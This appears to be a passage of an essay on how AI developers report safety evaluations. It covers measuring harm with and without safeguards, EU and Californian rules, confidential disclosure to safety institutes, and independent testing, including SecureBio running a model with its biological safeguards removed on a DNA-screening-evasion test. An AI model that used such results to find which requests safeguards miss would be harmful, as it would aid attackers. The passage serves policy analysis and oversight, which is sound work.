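Anthropic has changed the measure. A June 11 changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes a revised description of the safeguards on the development of advanced language models. Anthropic says the revised safeguard passes the request to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from Fable 5's other safeguards. The change addresses part of the criticism, but not the complaint about how Anthropic presented the regressions.

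### What rules have asked for

The clearest demand for a comparator came in the second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, which fills in many details that the AI Act leaves open. Bowen and colleagues report that this draft required developers to compare a model's assessed risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". It also required separate evaluations of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

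Even under this wording, a developer could comply by rating the risk as high without mitigations and low with them, and never publish a harm rate. "Without mitigations" could mean a helpful-only model or the finished model with its filters switched off. In the invented example of the two-layer chatbot, the choice between these changed the filter's measured effect by a factor of 20.

Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop the requirement, so the second draft is evidence of what its drafters considered feasible, not of what developers must do now. Anthropic lists the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

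The usual alternative is a general duty, as in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but did not explicitly require results from before and after mitigation. Developers under such a duty choose their own evidence, including the comparator.

### Reasons for publishing less

Developers can argue that a release is justified if they show either that the model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the released system reliably withholds them. Bowen and colleagues accept that either result might support a release decision, but they want both because safeguards that don't matter for today's model may matter for the next one.

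Security is a stronger reason. A helpful-only model is dangerous to keep because a thief or disloyal employee who obtained it would face no refusals, and making one just for a report creates that risk. Detailed results could also show attackers which model is worth stealing or which kinds of request the safeguards miss.

These concerns are a stronger reason to withhold the model and the test prompts than the rates. Anthropic already makes helpful-only versions for its own capability tests, so publishing how often those versions refuse would not require making a new dangerous model. Cost can justify not doing a matched training run for every measure, but it doesn't justify leaving out a test with the filter switched off.

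Bowen and colleagues propose that public reports state, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each capability threshold. Reporting only this protects sensitive details but hides how close the model came. If the threshold is 60%, models that score 20% and 59% get the same public result. For anything too sensitive to publish, they propose that companies give the full methods and results to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary. They also want such bodies to test unmitigated models themselves, under strict security rules. Article 92 of the AI Act already lets European authorities evaluate models, if necessary through access to source code.

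Confidential disclosure lets someone other than the developer check the comparator. The public would still have to trust the agency's summary, so the summary should at least name the comparator and list the safeguards that were on.

Independent testing is another way to do this. SecureBio also tested GPT-6.2 Astra with all its biological safeguards removed. On the test of evading DNA screening, this version refused nothing and scored 69.8%, close to the 72.8% that GPT-6 Astra had scored without safeguards. The model in which SecureBio had found a loss of refusals was therefore capable of helping with dangerous work. SecureBio published these results without releasing the model.

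By contrast, Anthropic recently began requiring outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on, citing its models' growing capability. Some evaluators still get versions without harmlessness training. But a tester who can't switch off the classifiers could miss a regression in the model's own refusals, like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra.
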